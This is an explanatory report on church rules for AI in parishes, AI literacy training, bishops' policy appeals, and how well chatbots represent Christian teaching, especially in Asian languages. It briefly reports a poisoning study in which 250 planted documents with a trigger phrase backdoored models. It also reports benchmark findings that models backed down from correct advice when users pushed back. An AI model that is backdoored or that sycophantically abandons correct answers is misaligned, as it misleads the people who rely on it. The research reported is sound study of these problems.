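The rules also cover almost none of the immediate questions, such as whether the chatbot should wake the priest or what it should do if she mentions pills or a violent husband. Nor do they cover who reads the conversation on Sunday morning or how long the company keeps it. She may also believe she is making a confession, but the seal of confession binds the priest who hears one, so it does not protect anything she types to a chatbot.

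A parish could deal with most of this by limiting its chatbot to a few tasks. The chatbot would give Mass times and the address, and tell people that it is a machine. When someone seems to be in distress, it would give the local emergency and crisis numbers and alert a person who has agreed to be on call. A parish that cannot find such a person should switch the chat off at night and put the crisis number on the page instead. Some people would lose a conversation that might have comforted them, but the parish would not leave someone in danger alone with an unmonitored chatbot.

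### What to copy

Bishops already borrow from one another. Menezes drew on a reflection by the priest who heads the archdiocese of Naples's communications service, as well as on papal documents. An Asian conference could put the best of the existing rules, with the repairs suggested above, on a single page:

1. A named person who is able to judge the result checks AI material before the parish uses it, and answers for mistakes.
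2. Nobody uses AI to make a real person appear to say or do something they did not. A speaker may agree to a translated voice if listeners know about it.
3. The parish labels realistic AI pictures, recordings and videos, and any translation made by machine.
4. The priest writes his own homily before he asks AI for help with it.
5. Nobody enters confidences into an AI tool.
6. No chatbot gives spiritual direction or counselling, and a parish chatbot always passes a distressed person to a human being.
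7. The diocese consults its workers before AI takes over their tasks, and looks again at each new system after six months.

The six-month review comes from article 10 of the Vatican decree, which requires a report on the likely effects before the administration introduces AI into its procedures and another afterwards. A diocese of thirty parishes could ask one competent person to record problems and keep a list of approved tools, instead of setting up a five-member commission.

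The Vatican timetable shows the risk of waiting for a perfect system. Vatican City State presented its guidelines from the start as a "compass" for later legislation, and promised implementing laws within a year of the guidelines taking effect. Its *Appointment of members of the Commission on Artificial Intelligence* shows that the commission drafting those laws was formed only after the decree was in force. A state with its own lawyers can work in stages like this, but a small diocese that publishes principles and promises the details later may never write them.

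One page of rules will not suit every church body, because hospitals and charities hold far more sensitive records than a parish. Catholic Charities USA's *AI Ethics Guide for Catholic Charities* (2026) refers staff to their own agency's AI policy and their diocese's, as well as to Vatican documents. This works if the diocese has an AI policy.

### Does AI training change what people do?

Church leaders put a lot of faith in training people to follow rules on AI. The Hawaii Catholic Herald (2025) reported that the Vatican's communications office has urged Catholics to develop programmes in "Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy", especially for the young. The FABC-OSC made AI literacy one of its commitments in Macau. Two recent experiments suggest that the kind of training matters a great deal.

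In *Digital literacy interventions can boost humans in discerning deepfakes* (2025), Dominique Geissler, Claire Robertson and Stefan Feuerriegel tested five short forms of training on 1,200 people in the United States. Participants read tips about the usual signs of a fake, saw those signs pointed out in pictures, played a game, practised on examples with feedback, or learned how AI makes the images. The training improved people's ability to tell deepfakes from real images by up to 13 percentage points, without making them distrust the real ones.

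Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru had a worse result with secondary school students in their 2025 paper, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly chose some students to read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. All the students then solved mathematical puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, half of which was wrong. Overall, the students accepted the wrong advice 52.1% of the time. Reading the text did not significantly reduce this, and it made students more likely to ignore correct advice.

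The experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, and spotting a strange ear in a picture is a narrower skill than judging an argument. Still, the second result should worry anyone planning a diocesan lecture on the dangers of AI, since a lecture is much closer to the text those students read. Neither experiment followed people at work, so it is unknown whether a trained parish secretary would check more translations a month later.

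A better session for parish staff would use their own tasks. The trainer could hand out a machine-translated bulletin with four planted mistakes, let people look for them, and then show what they missed. The habit of ringing the bishop back will also remain useful after better deepfakes have made training in spotting them out of date.

### Appeals to governments

Other bishops have focused more on public policy. The Commission of the Bishops' Conferences of the European Union (COMECE) adopted a declaration in Brussels in October 2026, addressed to the EU and its member states. ICN's *EU Bishops issue declaration on Artificial Intelligence* lists its eight principles, including that AI must not become a source of discrimination or manipulation and that governments must protect democracy and the rule of law. The bishops also want Europe to help design AI and take a leading part in governing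 it internationally.

The statement is two pages long, according to Catholic Culture's *EU bishops issue statement on Europe and AI*. That is too short for much detail, and a government could endorse all eight principles without changing a law.

In 2025 a group of committee chairmen from the US bishops' conference (USCCB) sent Congress ethical principles and policy recommendations on AI, according to the USCCB's *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity*. On 3 September 2026 the conference published a one-page list of ten steps for keeping AI at the service of humanity, according to Catholic Culture's *USCCB publishes brief text on AI*. That month it also set up a task force, after meeting AI experts and technology companies.

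Bishop Oscar Cantú, whose diocese of San José includes Silicon Valley, chairs the task force. The task force has eight bishops and three lay consultants (Christian, 2026, *Humans must remain in control of AI, says bishop*). In November Cantú told the other bishops that it would offer them formation, work with Catholic universities on AI education and press for safeguards in public policy (Catholic World Report, 2026, *U.S. bishops hear update on Church’s efforts to address AI*). None of these three plans includes rules for parishes, though bishops who understand AI better may write better rules for their dioceses.

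In the Philippines, the argument is about Pax Silica, a US-led programme begun in December 2025 in which friendly countries jointly build AI supply chains, from minerals to computer chips. In his August appeal, Cardinal David demanded that AI strengthen local capabilities, which is a much more specific test than "human dignity". A project could pass it by training Filipino engineers and buying from Filipino firms, but would fail if it mostly took land, water and electricity.

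Three days after reporting his appeal, Radio Veritas Asia published *Catholic Educators Join Calls for Transparency on Philippines' Pax Silica Project* (2026). In the article, the country's largest network of Catholic schools urged the government to protect the environment and give communities a real part in the decision.

### Should churches start with themselves?

A critic could fairly object that parish rules address the smallest part of the problem. A label on a flyer doesn't help a villager who might lose farmland to an industrial project, or someone forced by a gang to run online scams. Committees that spend a year wording a homily rule have less time to help either of them. Writing rules for itself is also more comfortable for a bishops' conference than confronting a government, so it may come to treat those rules as its whole answer to AI.

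The usual reply is that churches should first govern what they control. A bishop can forbid fake recordings of his priests without a government minister's permission. He also has a duty to people who use a parish chatbot, which he cannot pass to parliament because the parish chose to offer it. And if his own diocese posts AI pictures without labels, his demands for transparency from technology companies will be easier to ignore.

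The reply is right about responsibility but wrong if "first" means that everything else must wait. Governments will not postpone decisions about Pax Silica until every diocese has a policy on bulletins. The two jobs also hardly compete for staff, since a competent communications officer could adapt São Paulo's guidelines in a few weeks, while answering questions about land, energy and contracts takes lawyers, economists and people from the affected towns. A conference as large as the Philippine one can do both at once, but a church as small as Mongolia's may have to choose. In that case, it would make sense to adopt another church's page of rules and have its few experts work on what it cannot copy from others.

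## Would putting church documents online make AI systems describe Christianity more accurately?

Publishing church documents in Asian languages would probably improve some answers, mostly from chatbots that search the web before they reply. It would have much less effect on what a language model learns in training, because even an encyclical is a tiny part of the training text. In English, a shortage of documents doesn't explain the main failures researchers have found. Models tend to give secular advice to people who haven't said they are religious, and one sentence from the user saying so does a lot to correct this.

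The case for the Macau commitment is stronger in languages such as Tamil and Tagalog, which have far less text online, though nobody seems to have tested it in those languages.

### Three routes from a web page to an answer

Training is the slowest route. Programs called crawlers copy public web pages, and an AI company filters the copies to remove duplicates, spam and badly scanned text. The rest goes into the training corpus, the text from which the model learns. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), rather than storing the text as a library. In a later stage, the company rewards the kinds of answers it wants, which affects the model's tone and the subjects it raises unprompted. A bishops' conference that publishes a text today has to wait for a future model, and will probably never learn whether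 the company used the text.

Retrieval is much faster. The chatbot sends a query to a search engine and uses the passages it gets back to write its answer. A new page can affect answers within days, but only if the chatbot runs a search and the page ranks high enough in the results.

A specialised tool such as Magisterium AI, made by the company Longbeard, also retrieves passages, but from a library that its developer has chosen. It turns each passage and the user's question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. It can therefore match a question about "life after death" to a paragraph on purgatory that never uses those words.

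### How much does one encyclical count?

If *Magnifica humanitas* is roughly 40,000 words long, it contains about 53,000 tokens, since an English token averages about three quarters of a word. (Half or twice that length would not change the conclusion.) Many leading AI companies keep the size of their training corpora secret, but Alibaba's 2025 technical report on its Qwen3 models puts theirs at 36 trillion tokens. The encyclical would make up about one in every 680 million tokens of a corpus that size.

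A Tamil translation would make up a larger share of the Tamil text. Tamil is a very small part of the web, so a plausible guess is that 0.05% of the corpus, or 18 billion tokens, is in Tamil. Tamil usually needs more tokens than English for the same content, so the translation might take 150,000.

For retrieval, suppose the chatbot reads ten passages of 300 tokens each, and one of them comes from the encyclical.

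| Text the model works from | Total tokens | Share from the encyclical |
|---|---|---|
| A training corpus the size of Qwen3's | 36 trillion | 1 in 680 million |
| The Tamil part of that corpus (assumed) | 18 billion | 1 in 120,000 |
| Ten retrieved passages (assumed) | 3,000 | 1 in 10 |

A single paragraph can therefore determine an AI system's answer when the system retrieves it, while the whole encyclical has almost no effect in training. Adding more documents does not change this much. If a conference published 28,000 texts as long as the encyclical, they would still make up only 0.004% of the corpus.

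These shares don't directly measure influence. Journalists quote an encyclical in thousands of articles, so its ideas appear in the training data many times, and companies may give extra weight to sources they consider good. It also takes fewer documents to affect what a model says about a rare subject. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, among others, found that 250 planted documents could train models of several sizes to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular trigger phrase. A Tagalog pastoral letter on a local devotion that nobody else has described could affect a model's answers more than its length suggests.

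### One question in Tamil

A schoolteacher in Madurai might ask a chatbot, in Tamil, whether the Catholic Church accepts the death penalty. Until 2018 the Catechism, the official summary of Catholic teaching, did not rule out the death penalty if it was the only way to protect people's lives. Pope Francis then revised paragraph 2267 to call it "inadmissible".

If the chatbot answers from training alone, it will probably get this right, because the change was widely reported in English and much of what models learn in one language carries over to others. Its Tamil may be less reliable, and it could use a word for "inadmissible" that suggests the Church has merely made executions illegal. Training on a Tamil Catechism may help most by supplying the words Tamil Catholics use for doctrines the model has already learned from English.

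If the chatbot searches first, its answer depends on what it finds. A clearly dated page with the revised paragraph would give the teacher the Church's own wording. But if the only Tamil edition online is from before 2018, searching could make the answer worse. A bishops' conference that puts undated scans of its old books online might spread teaching that the Church has since changed.

A specialised tool is more likely to have the current text, but it may also have Thomas Aquinas's thirteenth-century defence of executions. In *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education* (2025), Kenny Ang, of a pontifical university in Rome, reports putting this conflict to Magisterium AI in English. It answered that the difference was a development of doctrine and that modern states have other ways to protect people. ChatGPT gave a comparable but less well organised answer. If the tool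 answered the teacher in Madurai in Tamil but cited a document in English, she might not be able to check it.

### What goes wrong in English

*When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026), the largest test of AI models on Christian doctrine, found few outright errors. Fourteen models answered questions based on 120 scenarios, and a panel of three other models graded the answers out of 100. Without special instructions, the models averaged 87. Their weakest subject was core doctrine, such as the Trinity and the resurrection, where they averaged 84.5. The panel marked 54 of 2,198 answers for treating a central belief as optional and 62 for being too general to help. Only about a fifth of the scenarios concerned core doctrine, so treating a central belief as optional was probably more common in those answers than in the test as a whole.

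General instructions to reason openly, cite carefully and refer people to human help improved every model's score and raised the average to 91. When Chao also asked the models to compare Christian traditions, the panel found 54 false claims about sources, so a user who wants a fair comparison of Catholic and Baptist views has reason to check the quotations. The scores are probably generous, because another model, playing reviewers from five Christian traditions, graded the same kinds of answer about nine points lower on average.

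The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical Protestant organisation, had seven scholars grade seven AI systems on seven common questions about Christianity. In *AI Christian Benchmark*, Graham (2025) reports scores from 40 for Meta's Llama to 64 for DeepSeek R1 and Perplexity. Graham attributes the gaps to the companies' later training, arguing that the systems learned from very similar data and that "no other theory" explains such large differences. That conclusion is too confident, because seven questions are very few and Perplexity searches the web before it answers, which could also explain its high score.

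The test also mixed accuracy with persuasion. Llama did poorly on the resurrection question after answering that there is limited evidence either way and that belief depends largely on faith. That answer does not misstate what Christians believe, though an evangelical may find it inadequate. Accounts of the results also conflict. Graham counted three systems that led readers away from Christianity and two that gave answers from all sides, while a later presentation, G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Christian Benchmark* (2026), reports two that led readers away and three that gave answers from all sides.

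The problem is bigger when people ask for personal advice. For *FaithfulBench*, Kadous, Olsen and colleagues (2026) wrote 555 dilemmas from eight traditions, 76 of them Catholic, and gave them to five models. After the first answer, the user pushed for the advice they wanted. Two judge models then scored the conversation from −1, for advice against the user's tradition, to +1, for advice a wise member of that tradition would give.

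When the user did not mention a religion, scores on the Catholic and Sunni Muslim dilemmas together averaged −0.03. Adding one line saying that the user was a practising believer raised the average to +0.40, and a one-page guide to the tradition raised it to +0.71. In one Catholic case, a grieving woman asked for a new budget that would cover weekly sessions with a medium, which the Catechism forbids. Qwen3 drew one up with $600 a month for the medium. The model could already identify the Church's objection to mediums without being given an encyclical, but it needed to be told that the user was Catholic.

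This counts against the Macau commitment on documents and supports the one on AI literacy. A parish can teach people in five minutes to tell a chatbot that they are Catholic. The habit has limits, since Kadous and colleagues found that models partly backed down from about one in six correct answers when the user pushed back. The one-page guide stopped the best models from backing down, so a bishops' conference might do well to publish a text that short for people to paste into a chat, as well as longer documents.

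Later training could have a similar effect without the user doing anything. In a companion experiment the same team describes, additional training on selected answers raised the share of replies with meaningful religious content from 1% to 30%. An AI company could do this with Catholic guidance, but a bishops' conference would have to persuade it first.

### Does silence count as misrepresentation?

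In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models 150 everyday questions about topics such as grief, forgiveness and marriage. Only about 8% of the answers mentioned religion. The researchers also asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect answers to such questions to mention religion.

The result is real, but the study's design exaggerates it. The team began with 343 questions and kept the 150 with the widest gap between people's expectations and the models' answers. People's average rating was close to "maybe", which is weaker than the claim in Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) that most people "expect" religious perspectives. One of the two answers the paper prints as examples of silence on religion advises the user to see a "spiritual advisor". The other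 gives the age of the universe as 13.8 billion years, an answer the Vatican's own astronomers would give.

Models do not seem biased against Catholicism. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, told 20 models about a user who felt drawn from one religion to another, covering every pairing of 14 religious and non-religious identities. A judge model rated how encouraging each reply was. On average, replies were encouraging about becoming Catholic and unenthusiastic about leaving. The models also favoured Sikhs and Bahá'ís, and were least favourable to atheists, agnostics and Jehovah's Witnesses. More Catholic text online might conceivably increase the advantage for Catholicism, but that would not necessarily make answers more accurate.

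### Asian languages and religions

All of the doctrinal and advice tests above were in English. Evidence from other subjects suggests that scores would be lower in smaller languages. MMLU-ProX, a 2025 test by Weihao Xuan and colleagues, put the same 11,829 exam questions to 36 models in 29 languages and found gaps of up to 24.3% between languages with plenty of training text and those with little. Newer models have probably narrowed the gaps, and results on exam questions may not carry over to doctrine. But a doctrinal answer can depend on a single word, so even a small loss of precision matters. SEA-HELM, a set of tests from AI Singapore, already covers Tamil, Vietnamese and Filipino (the national language based on Tagalog), but it doesn't test doctrine.

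A new church text in Vietnamese competes with many other Vietnamese web pages, while in Tamil or Tagalog, one good page might be the best result for a narrow question. Filipinos also mix Tagalog with English, and someone who asks a question in both languages may get an answer based entirely on English pages.

The participants in Macau also complained about how AI portrays Asian cultures and religions, and the evidence supports them. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) examined AI-written stories about life rituals in four Indian states and found that they overrepresented Hindus in every state. In Tamil Nadu, where roughly one person in eight is Christian or Muslim, Hindus remained overrepresented even when the prompt asked for diversity. In Odisha, asking for diversity produced more minority stories, but many were labelled simply as "tribal".

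Other studies have found different distortions. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) reviews work in which models often portrayed Islam negatively and Hinduism positively, and Christianity disproportionately won simulated debates between believers. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), four older models asked to describe people mostly made them Christian or unaffiliated, but made Asians Buddhist more often than they did other people, a pattern that would poorly fit a Filipino Catholic or a Muslim from Java.

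AI systems scored well on Buddhist and Taoist dilemmas in Kadous and colleagues' test, even when the user did not mention a religion. The researchers say this is because these traditions seldom require anything secular counselling opposes. That may be true of the texts they chose, the *Dhammapada* and the *Tao Te Ching*, but a Thai villager's Buddhism also includes merit-making, monks and obligations to the dead. No outside Buddhist expert had reviewed the dilemmas, so the high scores are weak evidence that AI understands Buddhism as Asians live it.

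Papal documents would correct very little of this. A model that depicts every Tamil wedding as Hindu needs training data that describes Tamil Christian and Muslim weddings. Parish histories, local hymns and accounts of feast days would help more than another translation of an encyclical, and a diocese already has people who can write them.

### Catholic tools

Ang reports that by April 2025 Magisterium AI held 26,323 documents, up from 3,600 in September 2023, and worked in 19 languages. The developer now claims on the App Store that the tool has more than 28,000 documents and works in more than 50 languages. The number of languages the tool can reply in doesn't indicate how many documents the library has in each one or how good the replies are.

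There is little independent evidence on accuracy. Soon after Magisterium AI launched in 2023, the Catholic news site The Pillar compared its answers with those of a theology professor and a diocesan chancellor. National Review reports that the tool did badly. Ang asked it three hard questions in early 2025 and judged each answer at least as good as ChatGPT's. On the third, whether a priest can ever ordain, ChatGPT wrongly gave a definite answer about validity, though the Church has never given one. Magisterium AI handled the history better but cited only the Code of Canon Law. Three questions are too few to establish an error rate, and the company helped Ang with confidential material, though he declared no conflict of interest.

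In *Unapologetically Catholic*, the rival company TrueCatholic AI says it tests Catholic chatbots, including its own, on the same 50 questions and publishes the results. Someone without a product to sell should repeat the tests in Asian languages.

Good answers also depend on the model, not just the documents it retrieves. *SpiritRAG* (2025) describes a tool that retrieves United Nations documents on religion. Two experts rated its answers to 100 questions, and the ratings rose when the developers used larger models on the same archive. Even with retrieval, a model can make things up. When a writer for Public Discourse asked Magisterium AI whether it could give false answers, it replied that it could sometimes misrepresent Church teaching.

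Its developer, Matthew Harvey Sanders, plans to launch a broader Catholic platform called Ephrem AI in 2027, according to ThePrint's *New AI platform for Catholics will answer spiritual questions, offer readings* (2026). Asian bishops' conferences could supply it with texts, but they would be wise to ask for a test in their own languages first.

### Locked pages and rival libraries

AI systems can't always use a text that is online. Many older Tamil files use fonts that turn into nonsense when software extracts the words, and a scanned page may be only a picture. Site owners can also exclude crawlers. Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025, so a diocese may be blocking them without having decided to.

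Deciding how to handle copyrighted texts is harder. The Vatican holds the rights to papal texts, and local publishers often hold the rights to translations. A publisher that pays for a translation by selling the book may not want to give it to an AI company. The Catholic Herald (2026) lets Longbeard index its 137-year archive for searching but keeps ownership of the articles. A bishops' conference could publish the Catechism and recent papal documents for free and keep books that still sell behind a paywall.

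Translation is the largest cost and the step where it is easiest to do harm. If a bishops' conference lets AI translate its backlog and nobody checks the result, later models will learn from the mistakes and chatbots will quote them as the Church's words. It would be better to start with fifty carefully checked pages on the questions people ask most than with a thousand unchecked ones.

Someone also has to decide which texts are "authentic", and Catholics disagree. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared a right to religious freedom, which traditionalists find hard to reconcile with the teaching of earlier popes. The traditionalist site OnePeterFive has questioned church chatbots on this point. By contrast, a critic writing for Religion News Service found that some of Magisterium AI's answers lean right and that its builders seem to leave out documents they dislike. François Mabille,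 a French political scientist, argues that the texts behind a religious chatbot act as an "implicit canon", according to Religion Watch's *Is AI learning how to transform religion?*. A bishops' conference has to select texts, but it can publish the list, with dates and each text's level of authority, so that people can see what is missing.

Better sources may also make people trust a chatbot too much. A contributor to Our Sunday Visitor describes an argument about transubstantiation, the Catholic teaching that bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ at Mass. His opponent asked for citations, received them, and then announced that an AI supported his own view, as if that settled the argument. Sanders insists that "The AI is not the Magisterium" (the Church's teaching authority) in Catholic Stand's *"Magisterium" is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT*, but the product's name and its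 fluent, footnoted answers make that easy to forget. Readers can correct for this by checking the cited paragraph, if it is available in a language they can read.
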